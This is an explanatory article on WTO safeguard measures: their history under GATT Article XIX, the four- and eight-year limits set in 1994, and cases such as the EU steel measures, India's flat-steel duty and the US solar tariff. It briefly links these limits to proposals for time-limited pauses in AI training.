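# WTO safeguard measures: time limits on emergency trade restrictions, and whether they suit AI training

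## What a safeguard measure is and why its duration was limited

A safeguard measure is a temporary restriction on imports, usually a higher tariff or a quota, that a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may impose when a surge of imports seriously injures one of its industries. The member does not have to show that the imports were unfair, for example that foreign producers sold below cost or received subsidies. The right to impose a safeguard comes from Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the basic treaty on trade in goods, which governments first applied in 1948. Since 1995, the WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards* has limited a measure to four years at first and eight in total. The member must loosen the restriction during that time and observe a waiting period after it ends.

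For the 47 years before that, there was no maximum. The history of how governments came to want one is useful to anyone who designs an emergency restriction. That now includes people who propose halting the training of the most capable AI systems for a fixed time, since they also have to work out how to make sure the restriction ends.

### The promise and the escape clause

WTO members promise one another ceilings on their tariffs. A member that has bound its bicycle tariff at 10 per cent may charge less, but it may not charge 15 per cent because its bicycle makers are struggling. The GATT secretariat once described the underlying assumption that protection should normally take the form of a tariff, and that successive negotiations would reduce tariffs and bind them against increase. The ceilings give exporters stable access to foreign markets. Someone who builds a factory to sell abroad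 can count on the ceiling still applying when the factory opens.

Governments make these promises without knowing what imports will do. The United States worried about this in 1942, when it was about to cut tariffs in a trade agreement with Mexico, so it insisted on a clause that let it raise them again if imports surged. Bown and Crowley (2005), in *Safeguards*, trace Article XIX to that clause. The usual defence of Article XIX is that without this "safety valve", as Montaguti (2003) calls it in *Safeguard Measures*, a government facing a badly disrupted market might give up the whole agreement. USTR's *Safeguard Actions*, a statement from the US trade representative's office, adds that governments have more room to open their markets when they know they can act quickly later.

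Bown and Crowley also offer a less flattering explanation, which is that the clause lets governments do favours for industries with political weight. Both can be true at once, and on either of them duration matters a good deal. Temporary relief that never ends is just a broken promise, and an industry with enough influence to get protection probably has enough to keep it. (Economists have a further reason to like an end date, which is that an industry may adjust faster if it knows when the protection stops.)

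A member must meet five conditions to use the clause, some from Article XIX and some from the Agreement on Safeguards. Imports must have increased, either absolutely or relative to domestic production, so steady imports can qualify if domestic output falls. The increase must result from unforeseen developments and from the member's own GATT obligations, such as a tariff cut. The domestic industry must be suffering serious injury, defined in the agreement as "a significant overall impairment in the position of a domestic industry", or face a clearly imminent threat of it. Imports must be the cause, and the member may not attribute damage from other causes to them. The measure must apply to imports from every source, except developing countries that each supply no more than 3 per cent of the imports and together supply no more than 9 per cent.

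Under the original GATT, these conditions were easier to meet than their wording suggests. In December 1950 the United States raised its duties on women's fur felt hats, and Czechoslovakia complained that the increase did not meet the requirements of Article XIX. A working party of GATT governments reviewed the complaint. All its members except the United States agreed that a change in hat styles was not in itself an unforeseen development, but they accepted that American negotiators could not have foreseen how strongly this change would affect competition. They found the data on injury inconclusive, called the question largely one of economic and social judgment, and gave the United States the benefit of the doubt. Bown and Crowley repeat an unnamed European trade official's remark that "we can always find 'injury' whenever we need to for political purposes".

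### How long the old measures lasted

Article XIX's only words on duration let a government suspend its promise "to the extent and for such time as may be necessary" to prevent or remedy the injury. In practice, the government itself judged what was necessary. The drafters expected such action to be short, although the article's wording did not require it. *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, a chapter of the WTO's official index to GATT practice, quotes two statements from the 1946 London conference, one that the article allowed a temporary relaxation of commitments and not a permanent revision, and another that such action would normally be brief.

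The hat case went the second way. The working party concluded in 1951 that emergency action should be of limited duration, and asked the United States to watch the market and restore the old tariff, in whole or in part, as soon as its industry could compete. The measure ended in June 1956 through an Article XXVIII renegotiation, the procedure by which a member permanently changes a bound tariff after bargaining with the suppliers. This was common, and seven of the first ten measures in the WTO index's list ended in a renegotiation, including the American duties on bicycles and on spring clothespins. A Greek surtax on apples lasted only from March to October 1955, but it too ended in a renegotiated tariff.

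Governments had notified 95 measures by the middle of 1978, and the GATT secretariat's *Modalities of Application of Article XIX* (1978) grouped them by duration. Twenty-nine had lasted less than a year, 25 between one and three years, 15 between three and five, and 26 more than five. These figures slightly understate how long measures lasted, because some of the short ones had only just begun. Excluding the 25 that were less than five years old and still in force, 26 of the remaining 70, or 37 per cent, had lasted more than five years. The American duty on dried figs, for example, ran from 1952 to 1966, and the list of measures as it stood in January 1995 gives no end date for Germany's licensing of imported coal, which began in September 1958.

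A majority of emergency measures ended within five years, although no rule required it. Canada's 1957 measure on strawberries lasted exactly six months. The minority that lasted longer might not have been enough on its own to keep governments negotiating for two decades. They were more worried about protection that never went through Article XIX.

### Export restraints and other ways around

Under a voluntary export restraint, the importing government asks the exporting country to limit its own shipments. These restraints were not fully voluntary, but exporters often had a reason to agree. Scarcity raises the price, and the foreign firms keep the extra money, which under a tariff would go to the importing country's treasury. The best-known example is the restraint on Japanese cars that the United States and Japan arranged in 1981. Bown and Crowley cite an estimate that it raised the price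 of Japanese cars in America by 14 per cent in both 1983 and 1984. The WTO's introductory page, *Safeguard measures*, lists steel and semiconductors alongside cars as products that governments protected this way.

Governments preferred these deals to Article XIX because of its rules on coverage and compensation, and time limits had little to do with the choice. A formal safeguard had to apply to every supplier, including friendly ones whose exports had not grown, whereas an export restraint could single out the country that was causing the trouble. A formal safeguard also allowed the exporting countries to demand compensation, normally a tariff cut on some other product, and to retaliate if they did not get it. Compensation became harder to arrange as tariffs fell, because governments had less left to offer. The WTO index lists ten cases of agreed or offered compensation in the 1950s, eight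 in the 1960s, one in the 1970s and one between 1980 and 1987.

A British case shows how voluntary export restraints replaced safeguard measures. In the late 1970s the European Economic Community used Article XIX to restrict imports of television sets into the United Kingdom from South Korea alone. Many governments objected that the article did not allow a measure against a single country. The Community withdrew the measure in 1979, after concluding a voluntary export restraint arrangement. The arrangement continued the restriction on South Korea and ended the argument about Article XIX.

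GATT's director-general wrote in 1984 that such restraints clearly broke the rules, and were "outside" the agreement only in the sense that governments had not formally brought them to GATT for examination. Few governments had an interest in doing so. Cassing (1993), in *Safeguards in the Western Hemispheric Free Trade Area*, cites an estimate that the share of American imports under some form of restraint rose from an eighth to a quarter during the 1980s. Governments also made more use of anti-dumping duties, which respond to foreign sales at unfairly low prices and, like these restraints, can target a single country. Bown (2002) notes that between 1987 and 1994 governments took 18 measures under Article XIX and imposed more than 700 definitive anti-dumping measures.

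The textile trade is the most striking example of a temporary restriction that lasted. In October 1961 the main importing and exporting countries brought a twelve-month arrangement for cotton textiles into force while they looked for a long-term solution. A five-year arrangement replaced it in 1962 and ran, with extensions, to the end of 1973. The four-year Multifibre Arrangement followed in 1974 and added wool and man-made fibres. Governments extended it several times too, and it expired at the end of 1994, 33 years after the first arrangement began. All three arrangements started with an expiry date but had no limit on renewal, which seems to be why the restrictions lasted so long.

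### From 1973 to the agreement of 1994

Governments first tried to fix Article XIX in the Tokyo Round of trade negotiations, which opened in 1973. They discussed a maximum duration, according to *Safeguards*, an account by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The safeguard talks failed in 1979, mostly because the European side wanted to be able to aim safeguards at selected countries, and the developing countries, which expected to be selected, refused.

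After that, governments agreed fairly easily on the principle of a time limit. In a 1982 decision, ministers listed "temporary nature, degressivity and structural adjustment" among the things a new understanding should contain. Degressivity was the diplomats' word for loosening a restriction in steps. A 1984 report found a convergence of views that safeguards should not protect anyone for an unlimited period. The declaration that opened the Uruguay Round in September 1986 repeated the 1982 list nearly word for word but still did not specify a number of years. *Elements for Safeguards Agreements Outlined in GATT* (Raghavan, 1987) reported that Brazil and a group of five Pacific economies put forward working papers in May 1987, and that Brazil's delegate spoke of "the corruption" of the system through the abuse of safeguards. Yet as late as February 1993, Cassing saw no consensus on the agreement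 as a whole. The European Community was still asking for selective measures, and governments still disagreed about whether to ban export restraints or bring them inside the rules.

The text ministers adopted at Marrakesh in April 1994 settled these matters together, in what reads as an exchange. Governments gave up voluntary export restraints, which Article 11 prohibits, and accepted a maximum duration for formal safeguards. In return, formal safeguards became easier to use. If imports have risen in absolute terms and the measure follows the rules, the exporting countries may not retaliate during its first three years. METI says the rules were eased deliberately, because the strictness of the old article had helped push governments toward export restraints. The advocates of selective measures got a narrow exception for quotas, but a member cannot extend that exception beyond the measure's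 first four years.

The agreement gives no reason for its limits of four and eight years. METI reports that the agreement's basic structure came from Section 201 of the US Trade Act of 1974, then the most developed safeguard law. The limits are therefore better understood as terms that governments with opposed interests could sign than as a finding about how long an industry needs to recover.

The agreement also set deadlines for existing measures. Members had to end any Article XIX measure within eight years of its first application or within five years of the WTO's start in 1995, whichever came later. They had four years to phase out export restraints, though each importing member could keep one until the end of 1999 if the members concerned agreed. The agreement's annex lists only one such exception, the arrangement between the European Communities and Japan on cars and light trucks.

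### The limits in one table

| Stage | Limit | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional measure, before the investigation is finished | At most 200 days, which count toward the periods below | 6 |
| First period | At most four years | 7.1 |
| Extension | Only if the measure is still necessary and there is evidence that the industry is adjusting | 7.2 |
| Total, with provisional period and extensions | At most eight years | 7.3 |
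| Loosening (progressive liberalization) | At regular intervals, if the expected duration is over one year; an extended measure may not be tighter than it was at the end of the first period | 7.4 |
| Mid-term review | No later than halfway, if the measure lasts more than three years | 7.4 |
| Waiting period before a new measure on the same product | As long as the old measure lasted, and at least two years | 7.5 |
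| Exception for measures of 180 days or less | A new one may start a year after the last one began, if the product has had no more than two in the preceding five years | 7.6 |
| Developing-country members | Two extra years, so ten in all; the waiting period is half as long as the old measure lasted, and at least two years | 9.2 |

Suppose a developed country puts a provisional tariff on imported tiles on 1 January 2027. The 200-day limit expires on 19 July, and by then the country's investigation must have justified a definitive measure. If that measure lasts for the full first period, the country must review it by the end of 2028, and it ends on 31 December 2030 unless the country extends it. With the longest possible extension, it ends at the end of 2034. The country must then wait another eight years, until January 2043, before it can protect its tile makers with a new safeguard. A developing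 country that started on the same day could keep its measure until the end of 2036 and introduce a new one in January 2042.

The importing country's own investigating authority decides whether the conditions for imposing or extending a measure are met. It does so after an investigation in which importers and exporters can present their side, and it publishes a report at the end. The Committee on Safeguards, which is open to every WTO member, reviews the notifications that members must send at each stage and reports every year on how the agreement is working. If an affected member asks, it can also find that a country has skipped a procedural step. None of the Committee's functions listed in the agreement allows it to end a measure, so a member that thinks a safeguard is unlawful has to bring a dispute. The time limits apply only to restrictions that legally count as safeguards, and many other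 import restrictions do not.

### Use since 1995

The clause has been a minor instrument for most of its history. Bown and Crowley count 150 measures under the old GATT, of which Australia, the European Economic Community, the United States and Canada imposed 111. In the WTO's first seven years, members imposed 30. India imposed the most, with six, and the United States imposed five, while Australia, Canada and the Europeans imposed none.

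WTO members opened 4 safeguard investigations in 2022, 12 in 2023, 16 in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026), a post on a trade-law blog. They had opened another 21 by mid-June 2026, and the post's author thought the year's total might pass the record of 34, set in 2002. The members opening investigations included Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which had not used safeguards often in the WTO era, and the products included structural steel, rice, doors and breakfast cereals. The author suspected that Chinese exports were part of the cause but saw no pattern in the products.

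WTO notices from the autumn of 2026 add four more investigations: *Zimbabwe initiates safeguard investigation on pasta products* (opened on 18 September), *The Philippines launches safeguard investigation on pork* (9 October), *South Africa notifies launch of safeguard investigation into certain non-wired float glass* (3 November) and *EU launches safeguard investigation into certain composite input materials* (23 November). That makes at least 25 for the year. The true number may well be higher, because this total adds individual notices to a count from June and could miss investigations from the summer. On these figures, the 2002 record still stands. Some of the investigations will end without a measure.

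At its meeting on 26 October 2026, the Committee had 48 agenda items on safeguard actions, the most it has ever had, according to a WTO (2026) note on the meeting. Switzerland and Japan both remarked on the growing use of safeguards. Safeguards are a small part of a wider rise in trade restrictions. In a November report, the WTO (2026) counted 333 new trade-restrictive measures of other kinds in the first half of the year, more than in the whole of 2025. Import restrictions that members have introduced since 2009 and not removed now cover 21.3 per cent of world imports.

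## Provisional measures and the 200-day limit

A full safeguard investigation takes months. The European Union normally has to finish one within nine months, or eleven in exceptional cases. A government facing rising imports may not want to wait that long, and Article 6 of the Agreement on Safeguards lets it restrict them for up to 200 days before the investigation is complete. In the most recent example, the European Commission announced provisional quotas on hybrid cars on 25 November 2026. Imports had risen by 49 per cent since 2023 (Silva, 2026, *EU caps hybrid car imports with provisional quotas, halving China’s pace*).

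### The conditions in Article 6

A government may use Article 6 only in critical circumstances, which the WTO agreement describes as those "where delay would cause damage which it would be difficult to repair". A steel mill that would close in the fourth month of the wait and never reopen qualifies. A mill probably does not qualify if it would lose money for nine months and then recover behind a tariff.

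The investigating authority must also find, at least provisionally, "clear evidence" that rising imports have seriously injured the domestic industry or threaten to do so. The agreement does not define "clear evidence". The authority can make this finding before it has finished hearing importers and exporters, and requiring clear evidence presumably compensates for some of what it has not yet heard.

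A government can also consult exporting countries later when a measure is provisional. It only has to notify the Committee on Safeguards before acting, and consultations begin immediately afterwards, whereas a definitive measure requires it to give the main exporting countries an adequate opportunity to consult beforehand.

The measure should take the form of a tariff increase. The government can later refund a tariff, but it has no similar way to reverse a quota that kept shipments out. If the full investigation does not find that increased imports caused or threatened serious injury, the government should promptly refund the duties to the importers who paid them. The refund does not compensate exporters who lost customers or manufacturers who paid more for domestic steel in the meantime.

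The 200 days count towards the later limits, so a government that starts protection early also reaches the limit early. Otherwise the maximum would be eight years and 200 days, and every government would have a reason to begin with a provisional measure whether or not the circumstances were critical. Governments also cannot easily impose one provisional measure after another, because a measure that runs the full 200 days is too long for the 180-day exception to the waiting period.

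### European steel, July 2018 to February 2019

On 23 March 2018 the United States introduced a 25 per cent tariff on steel. Three days later the European Commission opened a safeguard investigation because it expected steel meant for the United States to arrive in Europe instead. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/1013* (2018) imposed provisional measures on 23 categories of steel. Importers could keep importing steel at the average pace of 2015 to 2017 without extra duty, and paid an additional 25 per cent on anything beyond that. The Commission regarded this tariff-rate quota as a tariff measure, the preferred form under Article 6, because steel above the quota could still come in if the importer paid the duty. It exempted cargoes already on their way that could not change destination.

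The case for urgency was weaker than it appears in the regulation. European steelmakers had earned a profit of 6.2 per cent in 2017, their best result in five years, so the Commission relied on a threat of injury. Its main evidence of critical circumstances was that imports in 18 of the 23 categories had risen by 26 per cent between the first quarter of 2017 and the first quarter of 2018. According to figures in the regulation's annex, the five categories it left out were the only ones in which imports had fallen appreciably, and the rise across all 23 was about 10 per cent. The Commission also conceded that it could not yet assess the full effect of the American tariff.

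The Commission's forecast was fairly accurate, though. Between May and September 2018, American imports of these products were 2.6 million tonnes lower than a year earlier, and European imports were 2 million tonnes higher. These figures do not prove that the steel kept out of the United States went to Europe instead.

The 200 days began on 19 July 2018, as SteelOrbis' *EU imposes provisional safeguard measures on 23 steel product categories* reported, so day 200 was Sunday 3 February 2019. The Commission adopted the definitive measure on Thursday 31 January and published it the next day, and it took effect on Saturday, day 199. If the Commission had published it on Monday 4 February instead, it would have taken effect on Tuesday, and steel could have entered free of the extra duty for a day.

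The European Commission counted the provisional period toward the definitive measure's three-year term, which it set to end on 30 June 2021. It also counted those months when it scheduled the first loosening of the quotas for 1 July 2019. The eight-year limit likewise ran from July 2018, when the restriction first applied.

### A gap in India

India did miss its deadline. On 18 March 2025 its trade-remedies authority concluded provisionally that a sharp rise in imports of flat steel (coils, sheets and plates) was injuring Indian producers. On 21 April the government imposed a 12 per cent duty for 200 days. It exempted steel priced above certain thresholds, according to S&P Global's *India imposes 12% safeguard duty on flat steel imports for 200 days* (2025).

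The authority issued its final findings on 16 August, day 118 of 200, and recommended three years of duty. The finance ministry had still not acted on them when the provisional duty lapsed in early November. Nobody had to decide to end the duty, because the government had imposed it for only 200 days. In mid-December, BigMint's *Steel safeguards at the brink* (2025) described an industry that feared an import surge and did not know whether its protection would return.

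The duty returned on 30 December. The Indian Ministry of Finance's *Notification No. 02/2025-Customs (SG)* (2025) set it at 12 per cent until 20 April 2026, 11.5 per cent for the next year and 11 per cent for the year after that. The ministry did not charge the duty on steel that arrived during the gap of about 53 days.

Indian steelmakers do not seem to have suffered much from the lapse in protection. Hot-rolled coil prices rose 9 per cent during December, according to S&P Global's *Safeguard duty implementation boosts outlook for Indian domestic steel prices* (2025), and nearly all of that rise came before the new duty. One distributor attributed the rise to limited supply. But the authority's recommendation had been public since August and many in the market expected the duty to return, so these weeks are a poor guide to what happens when protection ends permanently.

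The ministry dated the three years from 21 April 2025, so the gap used up part of the measure's term. An exporter might argue that a duty that lapses and returns is a new measure, which the two-year waiting period should have blocked. The agreement treats the provisional and definitive phases as one measure when counting towards the eight-year limit, which favours India's approach, but it does not mention a break between them.

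### Electrical steel, September 2026

Grain-oriented electrical steel is used to make transformer cores. The European Commission left it out of the 2018 provisional measure because imports had fallen by 17 per cent in four years. Imports then rose from 91,362 tonnes in 2021 to 191,056 tonnes in the year to June 2025, according to SteelOrbis' *EU initiates safeguard investigation into electrical sheet imports*. The Commission opened an investigation on 27 March 2026 and announced provisional measures on 18 September, effective from 25 September.

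The European Commission's *Commission imposes provisional safeguard measures on imports of grain-oriented electrical steel* (2026) describes measures that combine tariff-rate quotas with price thresholds. They cover the steel, the laminations and cores made from it, and cores already inside imported transformers, which the Commission calls a novelty. Cores inside transformers get no quota, and importers pay €1,140 per tonne of core. Breeze in Busan's *Europe’s Electrical-Steel Safeguard Now Reaches Inside the Transformer* (2026) explains that foreign producers could otherwise have avoided the measures by shipping the steel inside transformers.

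A provisional duty is an odd fit for large power transformers. They can take up to four years to deliver, so customers must have ordered many of those arriving this winter long before the investigation began. The duty can raise their cost, but it comes too late to change where customers bought them.

The timing also shows a tension within Article 6, because urgency is a reason to act early and the requirement of clear evidence is a reason to wait. The Commission called the measures urgently needed, yet they took effect 182 days after it opened the investigation, compared with 115 days in 2018. An authority that waits half a year for its evidence has a weaker claim that delay would do lasting damage.

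The measure is to last 155 days, according to a Korean news report (홍, 2026, *EU, 완성 변압기까지 ‘관세 그물’…K전력기기 새 변수*). It therefore ends on 26 February 2027, although the WTO's 200-day limit would have allowed it to run until 12 April. EU rules allow at most eleven months for the investigation, a period that ends on 27 February, so the Commission seems to have chosen the measure's end date to fit that deadline. In early December 2026 the measure was still in force, and a final decision was likely around February.

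The Commission needs the votes of at least 15 member states with 65 per cent of the EU's population to adopt a definitive measure. If it found injury but did not get the votes, the provisional measure would end. Article 6 as worded would not require a refund, because the refund depends only on the finding about injury.

### Why a ruling comes too late

Neither the 2018 steel measure nor India's duty ran past its 200th day, and the electrical-steel measure is due to end 45 days before that limit. These three are a small sample, since members have taken many other provisional measures since 1995. But the governments involved kept to the limit even though no outside body could have enforced it in time.

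Turkey challenged both the provisional and the definitive European steel measures at the WTO. It requested consultations, the first step in a dispute, on 13 March 2020, about 13 months after the definitive measure had replaced the provisional one. The panel, the tribunal that first hears a dispute, reported on 29 April 2022. It found fault with the definitive measure but made no finding on the provisional one because that was no longer in force (Raja 2022, *EU’s safeguard measure on steel products held WTO-illegal*). The panel therefore never decided whether a 26 per cent rise in a favourable selection of categories was enough evidence of critical circumstances.

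Complaining sooner would hardly have helped Turkey. Its panel was created 168 days after it requested consultations, though the pandemic may have slowed this down. At the same pace, a country that complained on the first day of a 200-day measure would get a panel 32 days before the measure expired, and Turkey's panel took another 20 months to report. A ruling after the measure has ended also has little effect, because panels recommend that a government bring its measure into line with the rules, and by then there is no measure to change.

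Exporters and importers are left with two protections, the end date and the refund. The end date is the stronger one because it takes effect automatically, as it did in India. A refund requires the authority that found clear evidence of injury a few months earlier to change its mind. The European Commission did so in 2019 for bearing tubes, one of its 23 steel categories. It left them out of the definitive measure and ordered the final collection of provisional duties only for the products it kept. Bearing tubes made up 8,663 tonnes of the roughly 29 million tonnes that entered the EU in the 23 categories in 2017.

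## Extending a measure past four years while loosening it

Article 7.1 of the Agreement on Safeguards allows a safeguard only for as long as necessary to prevent or remedy serious injury and to help the industry adjust, up to an initial maximum of four years. A government that expects its producers to recover in two years should therefore stop after two. The government makes that forecast itself, much as it did under the old Article XIX, but since 1995 it has had to justify a new forecast to continue past the first period.

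### The two findings

Article 7.2 allows an extension only if the investigating authority finds both that the measure is still necessary and that the industry is adjusting. Suppose the country that put a tariff on tiles in January 2027 wants to keep it beyond 2030. If the tile makers have replaced half their kilns, the country can extend the tariff, because they are adjusting but still need protection. If they have replaced all their kilns and can now compete with imports, it cannot extend the tariff, because they no longer need it. It also cannot extend the tariff if they have kept the old kilns and paid the extra profits to shareholders, because there is no evidence of adjustment, even though these firms would probably suffer most when the tariff ended.

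Both findings are easier to make than the example suggests. An industry may look healthy only because of the tariff. Article 7.2 covers preventing injury as well as remedying it, so an authority can extend protection for profitable firms if it concludes that imports would otherwise injure them. To conclude this, the authority has to predict what would happen in a market without the tariff, which nobody has observed for four years. The agreement also leaves "adjusting" undefined. New machinery would presumably count, and so might lower costs, mergers or a move into other products. The industry only has to be adjusting when the measure is extended, and nobody has to show that it will be able to compete when the eight years are over.

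To extend a measure past four years, a country must repeat much of the original procedure and send the Committee on Safeguards its evidence that the industry is adjusting. The Committee can ask for more information but cannot refuse the extension.

The country that wants the extension therefore decides whether it qualifies. A dispute panel can review the decision later, but its review is limited. *Does Safeguards Need Saving?* (Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Lester, 2016) compares a panel to a court of appeal. The panel checks whether the authority's published report gives explicit and adequate reasons, and does not decide afresh whether imports injured an industry. This leaves considerable discretion to an authority that explains its decision carefully.

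### The duty to loosen

A government can meet the Article 7.4 duty to loosen a measure at regular intervals by lowering a tariff or enlarging a quota. The stated purpose is to facilitate adjustment: firms that face a little more competition each year have a reason to start improving early, and they don't face all of it at once when the measure ends. When the government notifies the Committee of the measure, it must include a timetable for the loosening.

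Article 7.4 requires a mid-term review of any measure lasting more than three years. After the review, the government should, if appropriate, withdraw the measure or loosen it faster. It must then notify the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods of the results.

An extended measure may not be more restrictive than it was at the end of the first period. Without this rule, a government could cut a tariff from 30 per cent to 10 over four years and then start again at 30. Under the article, an extended measure also "should continue to be liberalized", weaker wording than the "shall" in the rest of the article.

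Article 7.4 sets no minimum for how much each step must loosen a measure and no length for the intervals between steps. Those omissions mattered in both the American solar measure and the European steel measure.

### The American solar tariff

The American safeguard on solar cells and panels ran for eight years and went through every stage in Article 7. It took effect on 7 February 2018 for an initial four years, according to *Crystalline Silicon Photovoltaic Cells* (2026) by the United States International Trade Commission (USITC), the federal agency that investigates safeguard cases. The tariff on imported panels began at 30 per cent and was due to fall by five points a year, to 15 per cent in the fourth year. Importers could also bring in 2.5 gigawatts of cells a year without the tariff. Cells are the components that turn light into electricity, and American panel makers bought many of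 theirs abroad.

The USITC published its mid-term report on 7 February 2020, two years after the measure began. *To Continue Facilitating Positive Adjustment to Competition From Imports* (2022), President Biden's proclamation in the Federal Register extending the measure, summarises the report. The commission found that prices of cells and panels had kept falling but were higher than they would have been without the measure. A month later it advised that a larger cell quota would help panel production grow and would lower the price of cells made in the United States. American law treated cell makers and panel makers as one industry, although they wanted opposite things from the quota.

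In June 2019 the US trade representative exempted two-sided panels, which generate electricity from light that reaches either face, so buyers could avoid the tariff by choosing them. President Trump ended the exemption in October 2020, saying it had weakened the measure. He also raised the fourth-year tariff from 15 to 18 per cent to make up for the lost protection. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exclusion from solar panel safeguard withdrawn, tariff increased* noted that his proclamation also mentioned a possible extension beyond February 2022.

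US law allows the president to "reduce, modify, or terminate" a safeguard if a majority of the industry asks for the change and the industry has made a positive adjustment to import competition. Trump found that American producers had begun to adjust, citing growth in their panel capacity, production and market share, and used that finding to tighten the measure. The Solar Energy Industries Association and others sued, arguing that "modify" covered only loosening a safeguard. On 16 November 2021 the US Court of International Trade held that the president had exceeded his authority, and it restored the exemption and the 15 per cent rate. The government appealed, and two years later a federal appeals court reversed the decision.

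Two producers, Auxin Solar and Suniva, petitioned for an extension, and Hanwha Q CELLS USA, LG Electronics USA and Mission Solar Energy filed a separate petition. The USITC made both required findings on 8 December 2021. Biden adopted them on 4 February 2022, three days before the extension had to begin, and extended the measure for four years. He also found that the extension would bring greater economic and social benefits than costs, a finding that Article 7.2 does not require. He doubled the cell quota and exempted two-sided panels from the tariff.

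| Year beginning 7 February | Tariff on panels | Cells admitted without the tariff | Two-sided panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 30% | 2.5 GW | Covered |
| 2019 | 25% | 2.5 GW | Exempt from June |
| 2020 | 20% | 2.5 GW | Covered again from October |
| 2021 | 18%, then 15% from November | 2.5 GW | Exempt again from November |
| 2022 | 14.75% | 5 GW | Exempt |
| 2023 | 14.5% | 5 GW | Exempt |
| 2024 | 14.25% | 5 GW, then 12.5 GW from August | Covered again from June |
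| 2025 | 14% | 12.5 GW | Covered |

The tariff fell by 15 points during the first period and by only one more point during the whole extension. Each annual step of the extension cut the tariff on $100 worth of panels by 25 cents. Steps that small seem unlikely to prepare anyone for competition. Biden's proclamation raised the cell quota once, at the start of the extension, and planned no yearly increases, so only the tariff was due to loosen after that.

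The USITC delivered its second mid-term report on 6 February 2024, at the midpoint of the extension. The Federal Register's *To Further Facilitate Positive Adjustment to Competition From Imports* (2024) lists the signs of adjustment in that report: increases in actual and planned panel production, company announcements of plans to make cells, and improvements in several financial, trade and employment indicators. Some of these signs were only plans, and in September 2023, more than five years after the safeguard began, most of the industry had told the government that the country still lacked enough cell production.

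The same producers asked the president to abolish the tariff on cells or raise the quota to 20 gigawatts. He raised the quota to 12.5 gigawatts from 1 August 2024. Five weeks before that date, he had again ended the exemption for two-sided panels, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import restrictions reinstated on bifacial solar panels* reported. Panels ordered under contracts in effect before 17 May stayed exempt if they arrived by 24 September.

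The measure therefore became looser after the second review, in line with the aim of Article 7.4, but the change came where the protected firms wanted it. American panel makers got cheaper components and more protection for their finished panels in the same summer. Treating cell makers and panel makers as one industry may also have made the extension test easier to pass, because growth in panel making could show adjustment while the shortage of American cells could support continued protection.

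Bringing two-sided panels back under the tariff may also conflict with the rule that an extended measure may not be more restrictive than it was at the end of the first period. Importers paid no safeguard tariff on these panels in the last days of that period, but from late June 2024 they paid 14.25 per cent unless the transitional exemption applied. The US government could answer that the panels were exempt in early 2022 only because of a court decision that an appeals court later reversed. It could also argue that the measure as a whole was looser, because the cell quota was by then five times its original size. Article 7.4 does not settle whether to compare the whole measure or each product separately.

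The measure ended on 6 February 2026, when it reached the eight-year limit.

### Turkey's challenge to slower loosening

Turkey's case against the European steel measure tested Article 7.4 more directly. The European Commission had planned to enlarge its duty-free quotas by 5 per cent a year, and Turkey complained that the actual increases were smaller, according to the Cyprus Mail's *WTO backs some Turkish claims against EU steel import curbs* (2022). The Commission began a review on 17 May 2019, three and a half months after the definitive measure took effect, and adopted changes on 26 September, according to a report on Turkey's panel request by the Third World Network, a research and advocacy organisation. One of the changes cut the quotas' annual growth from 5 per cent to 3 per cent.

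Turkey had a reasonable argument. Exporters had seen a timetable, and the Commission had replaced it with a less generous one. After a mid-term review, Article 7.4 envisages only withdrawal or faster loosening, and the Commission's review had produced slower loosening. (Strictly, the mid-term rule did not yet apply, because the first term of the steel measure was about two and a half weeks short of three years.)

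In its report of 29 April 2022, the panel found that Turkey had not established a breach of Article 7.4 through either the slower pace or the other changes that Turkey said had made the measure more restrictive. As Raja reported, the panel also rejected the same complaints under Article 5.1, which limits a safeguard to what is necessary to deal with the injury and facilitate adjustment.

The wording of Article 7.4 supports this outcome. It requires the government to loosen the measure progressively, and quotas that grow by 3 per cent a year still do that. The explicit ban on a more restrictive measure applies only to extensions, and the changes Turkey challenged all dated from the first period. The agreement requires a government to provide a timetable when it notifies a measure, but does not expressly require the government to follow it.

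After this ruling, a government can probably satisfy the duty with small steps, and it can make them smaller than the ones it announced. It must still keep loosening the measure at regular intervals. A tariff that stayed at 25 per cent for four years, with no growth in any quota, would breach the article, and so would an extended measure that returned to an earlier and stricter level. These limits do little to help an exporter predict how much it can sell in three years' time.

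The Commission later went much further than the change Turkey had challenged. When it extended the steel measure for the second time, in 2024, it recalled that its 2021 extension had found both that protection was still necessary and that steelmakers were adjusting. The quotas were by then due to grow by 1 per cent a year. In March 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/612* (2025) cut that to 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 tonnes on a quota of a million. An exporter could argue that such a small increase is not meaningful liberalization, but Article 7.4 gives no figure to support the argument.

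### What the panel objected to in the steel measure

Turkey's successful claims concerned the Commission's original reasons for imposing the measure. The Commission had described several unforeseen developments, including excess steelmaking capacity around the world, but had not established that imports rose because of them. It had also failed to identify the trade obligations that contributed to the increase. Both failures breached Article XIX. The panel also found that two central elements of the Commission's finding of a threat of serious injury did not meet the requirement in Article 4.1(b) of the agreement that such a finding be "based on facts".

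The problem with the finding of a threat of injury was that the steelmakers had done well in 2017, so the Commission had to explain why they were nevertheless close to serious injury. Its explanation relied partly on anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties and partly on market conditions that it thought had helped temporarily. According to Turkey's summary of the ruling, the panel answered that those conditions affected imports and domestic producers in similar ways, and that a further rise in imports would not automatically mean imminent serious injury.

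Several of Turkey's broader objections failed. For example, Turkey argued that the Commission was really applying 26 separate safeguards to 26 products and should have justified each one, but the panel did not accept that the Commission's approach broke the rules. Turkey also asked the panel to suggest that the EU revoke the measure. The panel declined and left the choice of remedy to the EU.

Neither side appealed, and the two governments agreed that the EU would comply by 16 January 2023. Four days before that deadline, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/104* (2023) added an annex of further reasons to the original regulation, with retroactive effect from 2 February 2019. The restriction itself remained in place unchanged, as Agence Europe's *After WTO report, EU amends regulation instituting steel safeguard measure* reported.

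The annex gives a fuller argument than the original regulation. Steelmakers with idle capacity have an incentive to sell abroad, since they must pay for their plants whether or not they use them, and the EU was an attractive place to sell. It took between 13.8 and 18.4 per cent of the world's steel imports in the years before the investigation. The Commission found that from 2017 to 2018 the main countries supplying the EU increased their sales there by more than 3 million tonnes, or 14 per cent, while their exports to other markets fell by more than 11 million tonnes. Other countries had imposed more than 300 trade-defence measures on steel between 2013 and 2017, which left exporters with fewer places to sell.

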